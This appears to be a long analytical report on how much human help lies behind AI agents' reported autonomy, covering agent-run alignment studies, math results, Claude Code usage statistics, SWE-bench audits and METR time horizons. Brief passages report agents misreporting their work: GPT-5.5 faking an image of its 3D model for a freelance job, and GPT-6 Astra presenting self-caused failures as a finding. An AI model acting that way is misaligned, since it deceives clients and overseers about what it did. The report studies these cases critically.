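In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the early version's score on the simulated conversations to 65 per cent. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. In this study the agent could only write training data, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

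### The same kind of work without a score

Much alignment research has no benchmark, so someone has to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models make that judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality. For each pair, a model had to say which proposal the researcher preferred.

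The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that another researcher would have agreed on 77 per cent. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing.

Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. That implies it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues suspect that on same-question pairs the models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question and too little to whether it is good research.

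Together, the two studies support the claim that agents can find ways to reduce a failure once people have defined and measured it, but not the claim that agents can run an alignment research programme, which includes deciding what to measure.

But TASTE is weaker evidence for human superiority than its headline figures suggest. It measures agreement with researchers, and nobody ran the proposals to see which would have worked. The researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed the proposals. Human ideas also gave the agents no advantage in the first study. An agent with poor taste by human standards may do well where it can test 150 ideas quickly, but it may do badly where each test takes a year.

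### Four solutions from 700 open problems

Mathematics is a good place to look for autonomous work because an agent needs no laboratory and the standard of success is clear. Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, produced two results that *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes as autonomous.

For one paper, the research team asked Aletheia to calculate quantities called eigenweights for all the classical groups, which are standard families of symmetries. It worked out all of the paper's mathematics without human intervention. People chose the question, which often takes a mathematician's judgement because a good question has to be both unsolved and within reach. The claim covers only the paper's "mathematical content", so an auditor would ask separately who wrote the text.

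In the other, the team gave Aletheia 700 open problems. The system narrowed down its answers by checking them and searching the literature, and then human experts judged whether the remaining answers were correct and new. Four problems counted as solved autonomously.

Four out of 700 is about 0.6 per cent, so someone who read only about the four solutions would greatly overestimate Aletheia's chance of solving the next problem on the list. The low rate does not make the four solutions less valuable, since a proof is equally true whether it came from the first attempt or the seven-hundredth, but it does affect the amount of human work. If experts had to read 20 wrong answers for each correct one, their reading would be the largest part of the project's work, so the number of answers they read is as important as the number that passed.

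The name of a system doesn't show how much human help went into a result. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a workspace in which a mathematician directs several agents and redirects them as the research develops. The workspace's designers expect to use engines such as Aletheia inside it, so the same engine could prove one theorem alone and another under constant human steering. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which AI did much of the discovery and mathematicians then checked, digested and presented the result.

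AI has since gone much further than Aletheia's four problems, proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This question about prime numbers had been open since 1859. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that the proof came via Claude and is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody could have picked this problem afterwards for being easy. The computer check also removes most of the worry that people quietly repaired a faulty argument, since a faulty one would not pass. But a Lean file cannot show how many people suggested ideas, so establishing whether Claude worked alone would still require the prompts and logs.

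### Eight hundred software fixes in a month

In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand (API errors are failed requests between programs). The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years.

The estimate is plausible. Four years contain about 920 working days, so it works out to a little over one day per fix. But few companies would have assigned an engineer to such a job for that long, so the estimate does not mean that Anthropic saved four years of wages. Without Claude, most of the errors would probably have remained.

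The number of fixes also limits how closely one person could have supervised them. April 2026 had 22 working days, or 176 hours at eight hours a day. An engineer who did nothing else could have spent at most 13 minutes on each fix. That is enough time to read a small change but not to work out the solution independently, so Claude must have done most of the detailed work unless many other people were involved.

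The job also suited an agent because servers count failed requests automatically, which made Claude's progress measurable, much like that of the agents in the alignment study. To credit Claude with the whole project, a reader would need to know who decided that these errors were worth fixing, how many fixes reviewers rejected, and whether any that shipped caused problems later. The result would be impressive even with heavy supervision. If reviewers had spent a combined 15 minutes on each fix, the total would be 200 hours, or less than 3 per cent of the four years.

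### How long agents run and how often people step in

Most software work with agents is less spectacular, and researchers have measured much of it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. The study timed each turn, from when Claude starts on an instruction until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

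The median turn took about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand turns went from lasting under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. The second figure attracts attention, but both describe the same product. Neither measures ability well, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn.

Run time is also different from a time horizon, which measures how long a task takes a skilled human. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated at the time that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled human nearly five hours. A model can do that work much faster than a human, so a 45-minute turn does not contradict the estimate.

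Experienced users let Claude act without approving each step in over 40 per cent of sessions, about twice the rate of new users. They also interrupted it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. A rising interruption rate can therefore come from users who trust the agent more.

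*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real programming sessions, reports similar interruption rates, from 3.5 to 5.2 per cent. But users objected to the agent's work after about 46 per cent of their prompts, usually by asking for a correction once it had finished. From the same sessions, a company could truthfully report either that users interrupt its agent about one time in twenty or that they object to its work nearly half the time.

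Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session has about four prompts. If users push back after 46 per cent of them, they make nearly two corrections per session. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar figure, typically one or two rounds of human intervention per proposed code change, though the products and definitions differ.

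Counts of corrections do not show who made the important choices. Anthropic had an AI model read about 400,000 sessions and list the decisions in each. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions on what to do but only 20 per cent of those on how to do it. It is therefore usually accurate to say that Claude wrote the program, but not that it built the product by itself. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for expert users, compared with 5 for novices, and the experts' sessions were more than twice as likely to end in a success that the researchers could verify.

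The number of lines an agent writes can be more than twice the number that people keep. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites Baumann and colleagues' analysis of 6,000 sessions, in which only 44 per cent of agent-written code survived into the final version. The other 56 per cent was not all wrong, since people discard code for many reasons, including a change of mind.

All these figures probably overstate how much help agents need now. The studies of Claude Code cover interactive sessions and leave out agents that run with no user present, which Anthropic says account for a substantial share of activity. The models have also improved since. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that by June 2026, a quarter of sampled users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had delegated work that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. That share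 counts users whether or not Codex finished the work.

A security test in December provides stronger evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated company network. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking but had planted no weakness in the network, so the agents had to find the way in themselves. That makes it hard to argue that the people who built the test had led them to the answer.

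The best single measure of help may be how much human time a finished task took. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compares the hours people spent with an AI model's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. Across 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff, the estimated time saving ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The estimates are rough, but the method counts every kind of attention a person gives during the work, from writing the prompt to correcting the result.

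### Levels of autonomy for agents

Several researchers have proposed levels of autonomy for AI agents, like those for cars. These levels have the same weakness, since they do not include how often a human helps. The proposals also conflict with one another.

"Level 4" autonomy means regular human steering on one scale and almost none on another. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, level 4 is the highest. A person provides an idea and a plan, and the agent works for hours or days while the person checks in from time to time and adjusts the priorities. The definition includes human review. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an AI model, has a five-level scale for running experiments. At level 4 the agent needs only a goal and a budget, and at level 5 it also chooses the research questions.

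On the second scale, the agents in the alignment study come close to level 4, since people gave them a goal and limits and the agents ran successive experiments themselves. They are well short of level 5.

*MatHarness* (2026), a paper on an agent for materials science, counts the help instead. It divides human intervention into two parts:

total intervention = one-time capability building + oversight in each run

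The one-time part includes corrections that people wrote into the agent's instructions, such as a rule against stopping other users' jobs on shared chips. Oversight in each run covers setting the objective, steering at major decisions and deciding when to stop. The paper lists the interventions and argues that only the oversight in each run measures the agent's continuing autonomy, because the one-time effort per project shrinks towards zero as the agent does more projects.

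This is the same arithmetic as for a fleet of cars, and it has the same limitation. The corrections are a one-time effort only if the next project resembles the last. An agent that moves to a new kind of material may need new corrections, as a robotaxi company needs a new map for each city. For a claim about a single finished project, both parts count, because the agent could not have finished without either. A few steering decisions may also matter more than their number suggests, if the agent would have gone wrong without them.

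An itemised list like this would make a good disclosure card for any result that a laboratory calls autonomous. If the card also included the exact prompt, the number of attempts and the hours of human time, an auditor could find answers to most of their questions on one page. The laboratory could add a level of autonomy, provided it states whose scale it used.

### Where agents differ from cars

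The biggest difference between an AI agent and a driverless car is that the agent can retry. If an agent succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If a program can recognise the successful attempt, the user gets a working result that often, even though most attempts fail. A car gets one attempt at each junction, and a failure there may be a crash.

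The advantage depends on the check, because without one a person has to read up to ten answers to find the good one, and the 97 per cent figure leaves out that human help. Attempts are also rarely independent, because an agent that misinterprets a task once will often misinterpret it again.

People can also undo many software errors. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, which makes most runs safer than that and some much riskier.

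An error is also reversible only if someone notices it, and a security weakness can go unnoticed for years in a program that works. In the *SWE-chat* sessions where users left all the code to the agent, the new code introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote alone.

An agent that needs help can usually wait without disrupting other people. Waymo's cars blocked streets when too few people answered their requests, but a stalled programming task delays mainly the person who wants the program. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an agent that asks the user a question, continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and waits only for consequential decisions. A company can therefore run many agents with few helpers and let the requests queue. This doesn't hold for agents that run live systems, where a pause can do harm.

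Driving has no equivalent of formal proof. A robotaxi fleet would have to drive well over a hundred million miles without a fatal crash to show that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers, and the result would cover only the roads and conditions in which it drove. A computer can check a Lean proof completely, and the theorem then holds in every case it covers. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can do so by reading a short definition instead of the whole proof. Software tests fall between the two, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody thought to try.

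These differences weaken any forecast that agents will be as late as driverless cars. The history of driverless cars is a better guide to jobs like negotiating a contract, where an agent gets one attempt, mistakes are permanent and only an expert can tell good work from bad, than to jobs like searching for a proof.

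## Judging a benchmark that rests on a prepared environment

One impressive result is a poor guide to how an agent will do on the next task, so companies and forecasters usually cite benchmark scores instead. In most coding benchmarks, people have already installed the software, stated the task and written the check for success. A score earned in such a prepared environment may not hold elsewhere, just as a robotaxi's record may not hold outside its operational design domain.

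SWE-bench Verified is a good benchmark to examine because it was long the usual measure of how well AI agents program, and several groups have since checked it in different ways.

### What people did before the model started

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share their projects' code. A user reports a bug or requests a feature by opening an "issue". A programmer can propose a solution in a "pull request", and the maintainers who run the project decide whether to merge it into the code.

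Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only tasks where the fix made at least one failing test pass. They also dropped tasks whose software failed to install or run. That left 2,294 tasks, about one pull request in 40.

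These filters removed some kinds of difficulty along with the unusable data. The test excludes problems that nobody managed to fix, projects without tests, and software that will not install.

Many of the tasks were still unclear or unfair. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them. Three developers rated each task, and it was removed if any one of them had a serious objection to its wording or tests. They rejected 68.3 per cent, and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified. Most of these are small jobs; the developers estimated that 196 would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 more than an hour.

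Whoever runs the benchmark then has to prepare a computer for each task. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one such setup, in which each task gets its own container, a small isolated Linux system with the other software the project needs already installed. The container has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the part of the project's history that includes the human fix. It also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its systems. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, so two SWE-bench Verified scores can come from slightly different sets of tasks.

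None of this preparation is secret, and a human programmer would get some of the same help. But it becomes hidden help when someone cites the score as evidence of how well a machine would do work that nobody has prepared for it.

### How the grader decides

The model is given the issue and the code, but not the tests. After it edits the code, a program runs two sets of tests. The tests in one set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the problem is gone. Those in the other set passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the model has broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

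This works well when the issue determines the answer. In one task, a mathematics library crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the new test checks that it now handles that expression correctly, so any proper fix will pass.

Another task, from the original benchmark, involves a function that ignored one of its settings. The test requires a warning with the exact wording that programmers agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see, so a model could handle the problem sensibly and still fail.

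No test checks whether the new code is easy to read or consistent with the rest of the project. Maintainers care about both because they have to look after the code for years.

### What maintainers made of the passing changes

In March 2026 METR tested whether maintainers would accept changes that pass the grader. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these changes, 265 had passed the grader and 31 had failed. Five models produced the changes, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025.

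A maintainer either accepted each change or asked for more work and gave the main reason, such as a remaining bug, damage to other code or poor quality. METR made some allowances for the models by deleting debugging files they had left behind and asking the maintainers not to object to missing tests.

Maintainers do not always agree with one another or with their own past decisions. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged in the past. They would have merged only 68 per cent of these again, so METR used that figure as the standard:

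corrected merge rate = share of tasks where maintainers would merge the change ÷ 0.68

A model whose changes they would merge in 34 per cent of tasks therefore gets a corrected rate of 50 per cent.

On average, the merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the grader's score with the correction and 34.9 points below it without. These gaps imply that about 58 per cent of attempts passed the grader and that maintainers would have merged about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after the correction. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes even after the correction, but these averages suggest slightly fewer, about four in ten.

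The correction is uncertain because 47 fixes are a small sample. The true value of the 68 per cent figure could plausibly be from 54 to 80 per cent, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, since these were already in their projects. But only a much bigger error would remove the gap.

METR also found that the maintainers' merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's score, but the evidence for this is much weaker. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero.

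The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the work. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that agents are unable to write code that maintainers would merge. The study therefore shows how far passing the tests falls short of a finished contribution. If an agent succeeds after getting comments, the maintainer's time should be counted as human help.

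METR's earlier *Research Update*, from August 2025, estimated how much of that work remains. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects, after installing the software for each. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38 per cent of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed one of the agent's changes for each of 15 tasks and found none ready to merge.

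Four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting faults. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish a passing change, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. The estimate is rough and based on four changes, but it suggests that work unfit to merge can still save someone time.

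### Faulty tests and remembered answers

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, February 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks.

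In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests requires a function called get_annotation, but the issue never mentions that name, so a solution that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features missing from the description. One task describes a single bug, but the original programmer had fixed three at once, and the tests check all three.

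The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, a model could not score above 83.6 per cent. Yet Digital Applied (2026) lists a June score of 95.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Even if Fable 5 solved all the other 418 tasks, it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible.

Memorization could explain some of those passes. The tasks and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that models from three companies had been trained on at least some of them. Given a short phrase from one issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the human fix. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI thought almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting called edit_only that was not explicitly requested in the issue, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had this setting.

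But a strong model may guess a sensible name, and the engineers may have been too pessimistic about some tasks. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the 95 per cent comes from skill rather than memory. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation within the year, after auditing SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as well. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

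Some of these faults make a task too hard, such as tests that are too strict or requirements missing from the instructions. Others make it too easy, such as weak tests that let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers thought weak tests were the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. An accurate score could therefore be higher or lower than 80.3 per cent.

Writing new tasks keeps models from relying on memorized solutions, but the instructions can still omit necessary details. DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, uses tasks that people wrote from scratch and reviewed. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, still found that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks had underspecified instructions.

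METR found much less evidence that tests reject good work. When its maintainers reviewed the 31 changes that had failed the grader, they found valid changes for only one of the 27 tasks involved. But OpenAI's engineers judged whether a test could fail a correct solution, while METR's maintainers looked only at actual failures, so they could miss an unfair test if the solutions that failed it were also wrong. OpenAI had also picked tasks that were hard for its model, where faulty tests are likely to be more common.

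### Taking away one support at a time

Researchers can measure how much a support matters by removing it and rerunning the test. Few have done exactly that, but several newer benchmarks leave more of the work to the agent.

Some benchmarks require agents to install the software themselves. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports results for 100 Python projects. Claude Code succeeded in 73 per cent of cases, and SetupX, a system that reuses lessons from earlier repairs, succeeded in 92 per cent. *SetupX* (2026) explains how its researchers chose those projects, all of which had tests and 44 of which were easy to install.

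*SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which gathers coding tasks in 20 programming languages, reports a far lower rate, with an agent getting about 20 per cent of projects working in one attempt at each. It says more attempts should help.

The success rate also depends on how the installation is checked. According to *Dependency Fabrication*, 90 per cent of projects passed a check that only scanned the code for missing components, but just 38 per cent passed when the checker loaded them. On DeployBench, where agents must get a published experiment running, 102 of 181 failures occurred because the agent stopped too early, after running its own check that did not cover the whole task.

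Vague instructions do less damage than one might expect. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmark tasks with 718 requests that programmers had typed to coding agents. Users stated the problem and little else in 88 per cent of the real requests, while only 7 per cent of the benchmark tasks were that sparse.

They then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks in the style of the real requests, keeping the code and the correct solution the same. The success rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, or about 14 per cent of their original scores. The loss ranged from 4 points for MiniMax M3 to 8 for two DeepSeek models. Stating the desired behaviour raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, while giving steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference. The comparison did not include the strongest models of late 2026, and the agents could not ask the user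 questions, so the loss in everyday use may be different.

Other tests change the surroundings while the agent works. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes nine-hour simulated workdays in which agents must keep up with changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, but 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20 per cent. Without results for the same work under fixed conditions, it is impossible to say how much the changes lowered the completion rates.

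The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance jobs, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* counts 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. People judge whether a client would accept each result as at least as good as the professional's.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in mid-2026 Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent. Less than eight months earlier, the best agent had succeeded on 2.5 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model.

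The researchers also prepared the environment for these agents, giving them a client's brief, the input files and a computer with more than 30 professional applications installed. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) think the tasks in the index and in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. They still expect progress on such tests to go along with practical usefulness.

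The Remote Labor Index also shows the risk of letting software judge this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human judgements of older models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 per cent, nearly three times the rate human judges gave it, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8 per cent, more than twice the human judges' figure. It still ranked the models well. In one project GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, which a judge would discover only by opening the 3D model.

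Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, where the agents have to find much of the context themselves. The test covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65 per cent of the standards for the work, but that every result would have needed revision or been unacceptable if it had come from an employee. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs in its experiment produced no answer, and then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round with newer models, again none met the standard for employees.

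| Test | What people still prepare | What the agent adds to the usual coding task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software, issue and tests | Nothing | 95.0% (Fable 5) |
| SetupX's 100 projects | Choice of projects | Installing the software | 92% (SetupX), 73% (Claude Code) |
| RealSWE | Software and tests | Working out what a short request means | 45.9%, down from 53.9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
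| ORGWorld | Simulated organisation and its rules | Adapting to changes through a workday | 69.6% (Fable 5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index | Brief, files and applications | Producing a finished job for a client | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| Epoch AI's own work | Tasks and grading standards | Finding context and using judgement | 65% of standards met, no task acceptable |

The results in different rows are not comparable because the tasks and models differ. Only the RealSWE row isolates the effect of removing one support. The low score on the Remote Labor Index may be due more to its 3D design and animation tasks than to missing preparation.

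### How 80 per cent can become 42

A reader who wants to apply a benchmark score to unprepared work can start with a simple calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent scores 80 per cent when everything is ready. At a certain company, it gets the software running in 70 per cent of cases, and 75 per cent of tasks come with a full description. If the three rates are independent, and the agent never recovers from a failed installation or a missing detail, its success rate is:

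0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.42

The agent would complete 42 per cent of the work, although no single rate is below 70 per cent.

Independence is a strong assumption. If each failure fell on a different task, the agent would fail 20 + 30 + 25 = 75 per cent of the time and succeed 25 per cent of the time. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, it would succeed 70 per cent of the time. They probably overlap more than independence implies, because a well-run project tends to have both clear installation instructions and clear issues, and that would put the success rate above 42 per cent.

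Real agents can also recover by reading an error message and trying another version of a component, or by finding a missing detail in the code. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that an agent succeeds on a sparse request about 86 per cent as often as on a full one. The table shows how much such changes matter.

| Assumption about recovery | Installation succeeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None, so every vague task fails | 70% | 42% |
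| The agent overcomes half of the failed installations and half of the missing details | 85% | 60% |
| Vague tasks succeed 86% as often as clear ones | 70% | 54% |
| The same, with SetupX's installation rate | 92% | 71% |
| The same, with the single-attempt rate from *SWE-rebench V2* | 20% | 15% |

The installation rate makes the biggest difference, and installation is also the easiest problem for people to solve in advance. A company with hundreds of tasks for an agent in one project can install the software once and reuse the saved result for every task. The 80 per cent figure would then need correcting only for vague instructions. A company with hundreds of small projects would have to repeat the installation for each one.

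None of these figures accounts for whether anyone would accept the work. In METR's March study, the corrected merge rate was about 58 per cent of the pass rate. Also applying that ratio here would reduce 42 per cent to 24 per cent. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for newer agents, especially if they can respond to comments.

### When the score is too low

Benchmarks can also understate ability. GPT-4o scored 16 per cent on the original SWE-bench and 33.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, using the best openly available harness for each. SWE-bench Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. Much of the improvement therefore came from removing tasks that no model could reasonably pass.

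A weak harness can hide even more of a model's ability. On a smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-4 solved 2.7 per cent of tasks with an early harness and 28.3 per cent with a better one, so the first score understated what the model could do by a factor of ten. Epoch AI reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its harness, containers and token limits.

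Feedback helps too. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that criticised the first agent's work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The Center found that this improved the results without any human comments. METR's agents had no such critic, and a company that uses agents today could easily add one.

Benchmark builders may also remove tasks that have become too easy. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task from Epoch AI's test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. That makes sense for a test of what AI still cannot do, but it leaves one of the clearest successes out of the average score.

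### A checklist for reading a score

Judging a benchmark requires many of the same records as judging a single result from an agent, including the exact instructions, the harness and the number of attempts. The questions below also cover how well the score applies to work outside the test.

| Question | How the answer affects the score |
|---|---|
| Which tasks did people discard? | Removing vague or awkward tasks can make the score too high for everyday work, while keeping impossible ones makes it too low |
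| Who installed the software? | If nobody will do it for the real work, the score is too high |
| How much do the instructions contain? | Longer instructions than users normally write tend to raise the score |
| Has anyone audited the tests? | Strict tests lower the score, and weak tests raise it |
| Could the model have seen the answers? | Public tasks may reward memory |
| Which harness and budget did the model have? | A weak harness or a tight limit lowers the score |
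| How many attempts counted? | Reporting the best of several raises the score unless users can also recognise the best one |
| Could the agent ask questions or revise its work? | If real users allow this, a test without it may give too low a score |
| Would the person who wanted the work accept it? | Passing a test can leave more work to do |
| How many tasks were in the test? | With 500 tasks, a score of 80% is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way |

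A company can check the answer with a trial on its own past work. Thirty tasks, with no preparation beyond what its staff normally do, would usually be enough to tell an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 42 per cent.

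## Correcting a forecast for the human help behind the evidence

A trial on a company's own tasks shows what an agent can do now. A forecast also needs a rate of improvement, and most published rates come from tests that people prepared. A reader can correct for that preparation in four steps.

1. Restate the forecast with its domain, its reliability and the human help it allows. If the wording leaves these open, write several versions.
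2. Find a trend that someone measured under those terms, or as close to them as possible.
3. Estimate the gap between current performance and what each version requires.
4. Work out how long the gap would take to close at a fast and a slow rate of improvement, which gives a range of dates for each version.

In 2023, Cruise's cars started a remote session every 2.5 to 5 miles. In 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove about 200 miles for each stop at which remote staff helped. These figures suggest a 40- to 80-fold improvement in under three years, but much of it could come from differences in what was counted. Cruise's figure includes sessions in which the car solved the problem itself, while Waymo's may leave out help given to moving cars.

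### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend for AI agents is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve of success against human time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

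Nobody helps the agent during a run, but the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and most have automatic checks. METR times people who know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the code would often need less.

METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of them lasted eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new version of the task set, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a 40-hour work week, and that the horizon doubles every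 3.6 months. The 40-hour figure is rough because most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

The rate of improvement is more certain than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR itself raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent in January 2026 after expanding its set of tasks, and later lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent after fixing a modelling mistake (METR, 2026).

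An error of a factor of 2.3 in the time horizon shifts a forecast by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. An error in the doubling time matters more, because its effect on the forecast grows with every further doubling. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

### From half the time to nearly always

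Few people would hand over important work to an agent that fails half the time. The curve METR fits gives a way to convert a 50% horizon into one at a higher success rate:

logit(p) = β × log2(h ÷ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p). The slope β measures how steeply the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. It averaged about 0.6 on METR's original tasks, so doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8.

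Reliability of 99 per cent means odds of 99 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 7.7, so the task's length has to be halved 7.7 times, to about 1/200 of the original.

| Reliability | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 16 hours | If it is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 1/5 | 3.2 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% | About 1/13 | 76 minutes | 3.2 hours |
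| 99% | About 1/200 | 5 minutes | 12 minutes |
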